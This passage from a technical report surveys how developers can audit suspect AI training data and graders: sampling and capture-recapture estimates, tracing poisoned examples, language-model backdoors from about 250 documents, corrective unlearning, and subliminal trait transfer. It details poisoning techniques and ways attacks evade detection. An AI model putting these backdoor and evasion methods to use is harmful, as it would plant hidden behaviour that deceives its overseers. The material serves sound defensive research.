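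Another method compares what two reviewers find in the same batch and needs no planted faults. Suppose one finds 40 corrupted items, the other finds 30, and 20 items are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all corrupted items. That reviewer's 30 items should then be about half of the total, so the total is about 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different items, so both missed about ten. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which here is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

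Ecologists developed this *capture–recapture* method to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count disease cases. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version with a small correction, which gives an estimate of 59.5 when applied here. With the usual allowance for chance, the total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70. According to the study, the method requires a fixed population, reliable matching between the lists, independent sources, and an equal chance for every case to appear in each source.

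Reviewers easily break the last two requirements. If the batch contained another 40 corrupted items that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20 and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 100. A partial blind spot also makes the estimate too low. If 50 faults are easy and each reviewer catches 80% of them, while another 50 are hard and each reviewer catches 10%, then each finds about 45 and they share about 32 or 33. The estimate is about 62, but the true total is 100. If two copies of one model both found the same 40 items, the estimate would be 40.

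Dependence between sources can also make the estimate too high. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* describes two sources of breast cancer cases that gave an estimated total of 958, while pairing each with a third source gave 814 and 766. The third source showed that patients in one of the first two were less likely than expected to be in the other. Merging those two sources brought the estimate to about 803. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four inspectors. Adding reviewers can expose dependence between two of them, but the counts can't reveal a blind spot that all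 of them share.

An overlap estimate therefore seems most useful as a warning. If two reviewers with different methods find mostly different faults, many more probably remain. If they find mostly the same faults, that is much weaker evidence that few faults remain.

### When a few items decide the result

Estimating the average rate of corruption is reasonable when faults are accidental and each does a little harm, but not when an adversary can change the conclusion by altering a few decisive items. Suppose a safety report relies on 10,000 graded transcripts, but its main claim depends on the 20 transcripts in which the model had a real opportunity to do something dangerous. If a saboteur makes that claim false by changing three of the 20 grades, the error rate is still only 0.03%, which would pass almost any quality standard.

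Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They start from the amount of material that matters, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) considers a pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each made up of 96 pins and containing 2 kg of plutonium. A thief could take 8 kg by emptying four assemblies or by removing one pin from each of 384. Any instrument would detect an empty assembly, but a random sample could easily miss all four. A sample is much more likely to include one of the 384 altered assemblies, but only the slowest instrument can detect a single missing pin.

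Krieger and colleagues therefore look for a combination of instruments that gives the required chance of detection whatever the thief's strategy. For a 90% chance, inspectors would check 172 assemblies with an instrument that takes three seconds per assembly, 543 with one that takes a minute, and 379 with one that takes seven minutes. Even an experienced inspector would need about 53 hours, which the researchers call unrealistic. An audit of training data could similarly combine a quick automated scan for crude faults with slow expert reading for subtle ones. But it has no equivalent of the 8 kg until somebody works out how little corruption would change the conclusion.

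Game theory suggests how to allocate checks when the other side anticipates them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic model in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period. The other party can count the visits and chooses when to break the rules. The inspector has to randomise, because the other party would exploit any predictable schedule. In a retrospective audit, the saboteur has usually acted already and can't react to the new sample, but may have guessed how the developer would choose it. Drawing the sample at random after the discovery removes that advantage, as long as the compromised source doesn't influence the draw.

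*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting matter more than additional auditors, but that depends on what each improvement costs. In the example, perfect detection would raise the chance per audit only to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls at the same 80% detection rate would raise it to 80%. The 69% figure also assumes that each audit has a fresh chance of noticing the deficiency, which isn't true if every audit has the same blind spot.

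### Choosing which items to read

A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection. Auditors can use it without guessing where the corruption is, and it supports a statement about the whole batch. But in the example with three altered grades among 10,000 transcripts, reviewers who never miss an altered grade would have to read about 6,320 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

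When some items matter more than others, accountants use *monetary-unit sampling*. They draw individual pounds from a ledger at random and check the invoice each pound belongs to, so a £10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to come up as a £100 one. The rule of three then applies to money. If none of 100 sampled pounds belongs to a faulty invoice, the accountants can be 95% confident that faulty invoices make up at most about 3% of the total value.

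An auditor of AI work could weight items by how much they would change the conclusion. If each of the 20 decisive transcripts has a weight of 100 and all the others have a weight of 1, about 120 random draws give a 95% chance of hitting one of the three altered grades. But somebody has to set the weights, and tampering can distort them. When accountants sample invoices in proportion to recorded value, an invoice fraudulently recorded at £0 can never be drawn. Similarly, a saboteur who made a dangerous transcript look routine would have lowered its weight. The weights should therefore come from something the source couldn't influence, such as the original design of the test.

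An auditor can also give more suspicious items a higher chance of being re-checked. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), which is about security checks, uses known characteristics of people or objects to set each one's chance of inspection. This helps if the characteristics are good predictors of which items were compromised. The auditor should still give every item some chance of selection, in case the saboteur knew which characteristics would raise suspicion and avoided them.

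In a *risk-limiting audit*, election officials compare paper ballots with the reported count until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe an election with 10,000 ballots in which the winner leads by 4,000 votes to 3,500. With a risk limit of 10%, officials can stop after comparing 96 randomly chosen ballots with the machine's record of each, if all of them match. If the machine counted one of those ballots for the winner when it was for the loser, officials need to check another 140.

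The number is so small because a false result would require many errors. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so erasing a lead of 500 takes at least 250 misread ballots. The formula for catching at least one of 250 corrupted items among 10,000 gives about 92 items at 90% confidence, close to the 96 ballots. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), halving the margin roughly doubles the number of checks in this kind of audit. It roughly quadruples the number in a simpler kind, which samples ballots without using the machine's record of each one.

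Regrading stored transcripts and comparing the new grades with the old ones is much like the first kind of audit, and it relies on the transcripts as an election audit relies on paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" unless officials first have convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. A developer would need similar evidence about its transcripts, for example from hashes stored where the compromised source couldn't reach them.

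A single attempt disproves the claim that a model never tried to disable its monitoring, so *K* is 1, and even perfect reviewers would need to read 95% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding that attempt. For claims like this, it makes sense to set apart the items that could each change the decision, called a *critical stratum*, and read all of them. In the running example, this means reading 20 transcripts. At 70% sensitivity, one reviewer would miss a particular altered grade 30% of the time, but three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss it less than 3% of the time.

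A full review of the critical stratum proves nothing about the items outside it. The IPPC says the same about targeted inspections, which improve the chance of finding a pest but can't support a probability statement about the rest of a shipment. To cover both, an auditor can read the whole stratum and a random sample of everything else. If the random sample turns up an item that could have changed the decision, the auditor drew the stratum's boundary in the wrong place.

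### Screening in two stages

When there are millions of items, developers can have a program or model flag suspicious ones and have people read only those. Anthropic's 2026 scan of past transcripts also had two stages. The overall sensitivity is the filter's sensitivity multiplied by the readers', because the readers can't catch anything the filter failed to flag.

Suppose there are a million transcripts, 100 of them corrupted. The filter flags 80% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so people have about 10,080 transcripts to read. If they recognise 90% of the corrupted ones they read, they find 72. Even perfect readers would find only 80, because the filter doesn't flag the other 20 and so nobody reads them.

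A more lenient filter might flag 95% of the corrupted transcripts and 5% of the others. The same readers would find about 85 corrupted transcripts, but they would have to read about 50,000. Whether finding the additional 13 or so is worth 40,000 more readings depends on how much harm could result from missing one.

Sampling the unflagged pile is a poor way to check the filter when corruption is rare. In the original example, the pile holds about 990,000 transcripts, and a random sample of 3,000 has only a 6% chance of including any of the 20 corrupted ones. Seeded faults are more informative than sampling, provided they are planted before the filter runs. Seeds added to the flagged pile test only the readers, and could show a 90% catch rate when the filter and readers together catch 72%.

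### When to stop

An auditor can stop re-checking items when the largest amount of corruption that is still plausible is less than the smallest amount that would change the decision.

For example, a developer will release a model only if it cheated in fewer than 200 of 10,000 test runs. The grading model counted 120 cases, but the developer then learns that it was compromised. The decision changes if at least 80 of the 9,880 runs graded as honest, about 0.8%, were actually cheating. If reviewers have 70% sensitivity, the corrected rule of three requires them to find no cheating in a random sample of about 530 runs. If the grading model had counted 190 cases, ten hidden ones would change the decision, and reviewers would need to read about 3,700 runs.

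If the review finds a wrongly graded run, the limit rises. With one error in the sample, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, so the auditor would have needed about 840 runs from the start. Adding runs until the result looks good raises the chance of stopping when the sample happens to contain unusually few errors. Risk-limiting audits account for repeated checks of the results in their calculations. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that a sound rule for stopping or enlarging the sample matters more than its initial size. An auditor should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results.

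The developer does not need to re-check a sample if leave-out analysis shows that the conclusion holds without any of the tainted items, because corruption in those items then could not change the decision. Medical researchers make the same check when they recalculate a review without a retracted trial. Sampling is not enough when one hidden item could reverse the decision, or when reviewers may be unable to recognize the relevant kind of fault. The developer then has to replace the evidence by running the test again with a trusted grader, or else withdraw the claim.

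## Experiments on finding and removing poisoned training data

Sampling helps an auditor estimate how much of a dataset could be corrupted. If a model has already misbehaved, the auditor can also trace the misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Experiments on this usually give the auditor a deployed model, an input it answered wrongly and the full training set.

Most of these experiments used small classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as pictures of frogs and pictures of aeroplanes. In a backdoor attack, a trigger such as a yellow square added to a picture makes the model pick the wrong category. In a triggerless attack, the attacker chooses one ordinary input and plants training examples that make the model misclassify it.

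Researchers judge a tracing method by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags.

### Eliminating the innocent examples

A single poisoned example usually has too little effect to measure. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore tested examples in groups and eliminated the innocent ones:

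1. For each training example, estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model had not learned from it.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects are together.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster. This means training it a little further, so that it treats every category as equally likely for those examples but still answers correctly on the rest.
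4. Give the altered model the original input again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster was not needed for the attack, so set it aside as innocent.
5. Split the remaining examples into two new clusters and repeat. When no more clusters can go, the examples left over are the suspects.

The researchers measured confidence by the model's *loss* on the wrong answer, which falls as the model becomes more confident. In one attack, the loss started at 0.09, equivalent to a probability of roughly 91% for the wrong answer. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (roughly 98%), while unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (roughly 0.1%).

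The experiments tested six attacks on five datasets and traced 1,000 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset in the table. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are triggerless attacks that alter images imperceptibly and leave their labels correct.

| Attack and type of data | Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet backdoor, small images | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
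| BadNet backdoor, large images | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan backdoor, faces | 2.62 million | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses, faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, small images | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope, large images | 1.28 million | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew, small images | 50,000 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew, large images | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 97.9% |
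| Backdoor in a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The slowest search took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The poisoned examples it missed seem to have been mostly ineffective. Repeating the eyeglasses attack without the missed examples lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

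Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the method worked. One made the poisoned examples resemble clean ones, but this greatly weakened the attack. In the face-recognition test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the method's precision was still 95.9%. The method could also distinguish poisoning from other causes of error. The researchers gave it about 2,500 wrong answers that were ordinary mistakes or came from inputs altered after training, and it attributed none of them to poisoning.

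An attacker could craft a wrong answer that leads Shan and colleagues' method to blame an innocent supplier. They did not test this "false flag" attack. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and point out that naming a culprit also requires reliable records of where the data came from.

### Estimating each example's influence

Instead of using elimination, researchers can estimate how much each example contributed to the wrong answer. An example's *influence* is how much the model's loss on that answer would differ if the model had trained without the example. Measuring this directly would require a separate training run for each example, so researchers estimate it from gradients. A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients of a training example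 and the wrong answer point in similar directions, learning from the example also made the model more confident in the wrong answer.

One estimator, TracInCP, adds up this agreement over several checkpoints saved during training. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

influence of *z* on *x* = Σ *η*ₜ × (*g*ₜ(*z*) · *g*ₜ(*x*))

where *g*ₜ(*z*) is the gradient of training example *z* at checkpoint *t*, *g*ₜ(*x*) is the gradient of the wrong answer, and *η*ₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The dot product is large when both gradients are long and point the same way.

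Gradient-based influence estimates often miss poisoned examples. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains why. An example's gradient shrinks as the model gets better at predicting it. Poisoned examples tend to share a simple pattern that models learn quickly and confidently, so their gradients are tiny for much of training. The estimates therefore rate them as unimportant, even though together they cause the model's wrong answer.

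Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, *renormalisation*, divides every gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Suppose a difficult clean example has a gradient of length 10 and a similarity of 0.1 to the gradient for the wrong answer, where 1 means the same direction. A poisoned example has a gradient of length 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9. The original formula gives the clean example about 11 times as much influence as the poisoned one. After renormalisation, the poisoned example has nine times as much influence as the clean one.

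The first experiment used a deliberately easy problem. A model trained on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane", classified every new zero as an aeroplane, almost certainly because of the 150 planted examples. Yet none of the four standard influence estimators consistently put the planted zeros among the five most influential examples, and one ranked frogs highest. Renormalisation improved the rankings by a factor of up to 25 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

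Renormalisation also helped with four published attacks on image, speech and text models. In the text attack, 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000 made the model misjudge the sentiment of a chosen phrase. The renormalised estimators identified the poisoned sentences almost perfectly, while the standard ones did poorly.

This partly answers an objection from Shan and colleagues, who rejected influence estimation after trying an older version. That version had precision and recall both below 69% on a simple backdoor, and on the 1.28 million large images it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a later influence-based method that can start from a single affected test example. Retraining without the examples this method flagged removed several kinds of poison, and the method outperformed five other detection methods in every scenario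 tested.

### Tracing the supplier

A developer may need to know which supplier sent the bad data more than which examples are bad. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem when several data owners train a shared model without revealing their data to each other. Camel, an existing form of leave-out analysis, makes the model unlearn one owner's data at a time and checks whether the wrong answer goes away.

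Rose and colleagues showed, for an idealised kind of training, that this approach can fail completely if an attacker puts the same poison in two owners' datasets. When the auditor removes either dataset, the copy in the other still causes the wrong answer, so both owners look innocent. An auditor could remove datasets in pairs, but 20 datasets make 190 pairs, or 1,140 groups of three if the attacker poisoned three.

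*Poison Forensics* could in principle make the same mistake if the poison were split between two clusters. Shan and colleagues tried this, but the poisoned examples stayed close together because they all served the same purpose. Rose and colleagues, however, point out that the quick unlearning in both earlier methods differs from training without the data, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

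UTrace scores each data owner by how closely the gradients of their examples match the gradient of the wrong answer. The score uses only each owner's most relevant examples, because a simple average would hide ten poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten attacks on image, text and malware data, and report that it works at low poisoning rates and when the poisoned examples are spread across several owners. It can also store compressed gradients during training, so an investigator can trace an attack after an owner has deleted the original data.

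Honest suppliers of training data can look guilty if they specialise in one kind of data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in federated learning, where many participants train a model on their own computers and send only updates to a central server. If an attack makes the model mistake a certain picture for a cat, a participant with thousands of genuine cat pictures also appears to have influenced the mistake, because its updates push the model towards answering "cat" in general.

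The FLForensics method scores each participant's influence on the picture misclassified as "cat" and on an unrelated input also labeled "cat". Honest participants whose data is mostly cats score high on both, while attackers score high only on the first. The researchers tested the method on five datasets, by default with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, and report that it traced the attackers accurately.

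They also found that *Poison Forensics* and Hammoudeh and Lowd's estimator became less accurate on unbalanced data, even when one organisation held all of it. This matters when auditing AI suppliers, which often specialise. A contractor who wrote most of a developer's security examples would probably appear influential in any security failure. It would make sense to compare the contractor's influence on the failure with that on security questions the model answered correctly.

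### How little poison a language model needs

In Shan and colleagues' BadNet, Trojan and eyeglasses tests, the attackers poisoned 10% of the training data. A backdoor in a language model can require far less than that. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

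Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 documents the attack succeeded at every model size, and with 100 it did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

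Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. They saw the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as models grow, because larger models normally train on more data. Models of 13 billion parameters are still small by current standards, and the behaviours tested were simple. More subtle misbehaviour might take more documents.

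The number of corrupted items can therefore stay the same while the dataset grows, which makes them harder to find by random sampling. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long, the largest model trained on about 155 million of them. Reviewers who could recognise every poisoned document would then need to read about 1.8 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250, or about 85,000 for the smallest model. The larger sample would contain only about three poisoned documents on average.

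Tracing also takes a lot of compute at this scale. An influence estimate like TracInCP needs a gradient for every training example at each checkpoint used, so each checkpoint takes about as much compute as one pass through the training data. Small classifiers usually train for many passes, so the added compute is modest. A large language model typically trains on most of its data only once, so a trace with five checkpoints would take about as much compute as training the model five times. A developer with good lineage records could reduce the compute needed by scoring only the data on its tainted list.

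The largest language model Hammoudeh and Lowd tested had 125 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest model Souly and colleagues poisoned. Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests also started from a single wrong category, whereas a language model's fault might be a slight bias across thousands of answers, none of them clearly wrong. The auditor would then have no obvious input to trace.

### Retraining, rollback and corrective unlearning

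Once the auditor has a list of poisoned examples, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without them. This removes the poison's effect if the list is complete. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the developer has identified only some of the bad data. Corrective unlearning means repairing a trained model in that situation.

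One study tested repair methods on image classifiers trained with two kinds of bad data. The backdoor test added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and gave all of these images the same wrong label. The mislabelling test took two similar categories, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels on half of the images in each. Each repair method then received between 10% and 100% of the bad examples, chosen at random.

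Retraining had no effect on the backdoor when the researchers had identified less than 80% of the 500 poisoned images, so about 100 remaining images were enough to preserve it. In the mislabelling test, retraining helped steadily more as the researchers identified more of the bad labels. A partial clean-up may therefore reduce the harm from a careless labeller but leave a deliberate backdoor fully working. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise rejects retraining as the gold standard when some manipulated data remains unidentified.

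Souly and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of poisoned items left behind matters more than the share removed. If an attacker plants 500 documents, a developer has to remove 400 to get down to 100, a number that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. If the attacker plants 2,000, removing the same 80% leaves 400, which is more than enough to create one.

A sample can therefore reveal that a dataset is poisoned without identifying enough of the poison for retraining to work. The sample of 2,590 items that was enough to detect ten corrupted ones among 10,000 would contain only about a quarter of the corrupted items on average. A successful trace is much more useful, because recall in *Poison Forensics* was about 97%, well above the 80% at which retraining still failed. But a developer could not assume such high recall for a large language model.

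Another repair method, *selective synaptic dampening*, worked with much less information. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified bad examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but the model's accuracy on unaffected images fell by an average of about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. It also failed completely on the swapped labels. The researchers found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between categories was spread over many, so there was no small set of weights to shrink.

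If a labelling model consistently preferred insecure code, its errors would probably resemble the swapped labels more than the white patch. A test on medical scans is slightly more encouraging for that case. It used a method called Scrub, which pushes the model away from the answers it had learned for known bad examples, and this worked even when the researchers had identified only a small share of the bad examples. The scans had only two possible labels, so if one was wrong, the other had to be right. Preference labels also often involve a choice between two answers, so a similar method might help with them, but Goel and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

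A developer that knows which source was compromised can drop everything the source supplied and retrain, without having to find the individual bad examples. This also discards the source's sound work. The developer needs good records of where its data came from, because it also has to drop any training text that a tainted model generated, even if the text looks innocuous.

Rolling back to a clean checkpoint can reduce the amount of retraining, depending on when the bad data entered training. If a contractor's labels first appeared in post-training, the developer can return to the end of pre-training and avoid repeating most of the work. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run, because that data is usually shuffled. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average after only 0.4% of the training.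 The developer would also have to remove the poisoned documents from the data before retraining.

A checkpoint that behaves well may still have been trained on poisoned data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor started to work only after the model had seen enough poisoned documents. An earlier checkpoint would behave normally when tested with the trigger, even though the model had already learned from some of those documents. The developer therefore needs to choose the checkpoint by what data the model had seen.

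The easiest option is to keep training the model on clean data and hope the fault fades. Souly and colleagues tried this with the language-switching backdoor for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They had only three such mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. A developer would therefore have little basis for deciding how much clean training is enough.

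### When nobody has seen the model misbehave

All these tracing methods need a known wrong answer to start from. After a compromise, a developer may know that a supplier was dishonest for months but not have seen any harm. Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because they don't include its trigger.

An auditor who has no wrong answer from the model to work from can still look for training examples that the model processes unusually. Shan and colleagues tested four existing defences against their attacks. Spectral Signature looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in how the model represents its training examples. On the simple backdoors, 93% to 96% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On the malware backdoor, only 2.1% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and it found 15.1% of the poisoned examples. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, also did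 well on the simple backdoors but found nothing in the malware or eyeglasses attacks. On the triggerless attacks, the other two defences did about as well as random guessing. A clean result from any of these tools is therefore weak evidence that the data is free of poison, unless the auditor knows what kind of attack to expect.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also proposed a way to search for the attack's target. They reasoned that to change a model's answer with only a few examples, an attacker has to make those examples unusually influential on that answer. Their method estimates the influence of every training example on each input in a list and looks for inputs with an abnormal number of very influential examples. It then repeatedly removes those examples and retrains the model until the answer changes.

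The method can be used even if no one has noticed a wrong answer, but it can only find targets on the auditor's list. A developer could list the requests it most fears a model would mishandle, which could expose an attack on one of them. But to expose a backdoor, the list would have to include an input that contains the trigger, which the developer usually doesn't know.

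## Experiments on whether inspection can clear suspect data and models

Tracing starts from a wrong answer, so it can't be used when nobody has seen the suspect model misbehave. The developer could instead read the compromised source's output and keep whatever looks sound, but experiments since 2025 show that a language model's output can pass a fault to another model even when every item is harmless and correct. Auditors can also question the trained model, which finds many hidden faults and misses many others.

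### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. A teacher model with some trait answers questions that have nothing to do with the trait, and a student model trained on those answers acquires it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment as follows:

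1. Give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before every conversation) stating that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset.
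5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that, in the original study, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline model. Computer code and step-by-step mathematics also transmitted traits. Cloud and colleagues made another teacher broadly misaligned and removed numbers with negative associations from the lists it generated, but the student trained on those lists still became misaligned.

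Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could do the same. Their teacher, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, reworded 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, such as microscopes. Another model threw out rewordings that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. As a control, the researchers trained a second student on rewordings by the same model without the animal prompt, because training on any model-written text might shift a student's preferences. The table shows how much more often the first student chose the animal than the control did, in percentage points.

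| Teacher's animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences critical of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

For the right-hand column, the teachers reworded criticism of their favourite animal, and the students still came to prefer it. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the accepted rewordings detectably softened the criticism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

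Checking answers for correctness doesn't stop the effect either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models solve school mathematics problems and deleted every solution with a wrong final answer. Across five open models, the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while it fell by 0.2 points in the controls. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 13.3 points.

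*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the data, and none could identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal depended on meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If the signal depended on such associations, random noise in the model's weights should obscure it. Instead, when they added noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental connections in the weights, which no reader could recognise as a reference to cats.

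### Why the base model matters

The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate.

Suppose the model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its liking for owls equals *a*, and its tendency to write the digit 7 equals 3*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* by 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write 7s by 0.3. The student starts with the original weights and trains to match the teacher's 7s. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so *a* moves three times as far as *b*. The student matches the teacher's 7s once *a* has risen by 0.09 and *b* by 0.03, and by then it has acquired most of the teacher's added liking for owls, even though its training data never mentioned them.

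A student with a different base model might have a tendency to write 7s equal to 3*b* − *a*. Training it to write the same number of extra 7s raises *b* by 0.09 and lowers *a* by 0.03, which slightly reduces its preference for owls.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs shift by about *J*Δ. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows for a simple measure of error, the student's first training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

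Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction, whatever the questions were about. If the student has a different base model, it has a different *J*, so the overlap is no longer a squared length and can be positive or negative.

The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student acquires. It also fits a teacher with altered weights better than one with only a system prompt, although most of the experiments used prompts. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence that the overlap persists over many steps, but only in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

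An auditor therefore needs to know which base model the source and the later models came from. A developer's labelling model and its released models may well share a base model. A labeller that writes no text could still cause the problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which the biased teacher only selects from existing preference data.

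### Disagreements about how far it extends

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they trained models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student answered "wolf" 50% of the time when the prompt matched the one in training, but 13% with no prompt. Before training, the figure was 9%.

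They saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe, who also used LoRA, got one of their strongest results in the 8-billion-parameter version of that model, which named the teacher's animal almost every time after training. The results may differ because Hadley and Gultepe searched for the training settings that worked best for each model.

A developer can take only limited reassurance from this fragility. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. Nief and colleagues also found that the formatting markers present in every chat could be enough to bring out a trait when training and testing had no other text in common. However, full retraining may carry less risk than the headline results suggest, since most follow-up experiments used fine-tuning with LoRA.

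Researchers also disagree about whether using a different base model gives protection. A review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), states that the effect does not occur between models with different origins, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* accepts that transfer is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filters given a full description of the fault flagged less than 6% of the tainted items, and that the trait still passed between model families. The same kinds of filter caught most of the cruder poison in their comparison tests, so inspection is still worthwhile against overt faults.

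Madl argues that different traits are passed on through different parts of a model, which would explain some of the conflicting results. In a small digit-recognition network, he could closely predict how much of a trait the student would acquire by checking, before training, whether its first step pointed towards the teacher's change. No such advance test worked reliably in real language models. Checks after training could detect a preference for a particular word, but four kinds of audit missed a tendency to agree with users that had passed to the student at about 63% of the teacher's strength. A clean result may therefore mean only that the auditor used a test suited to a different kind of trait.

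### Blocking or exposing the trait

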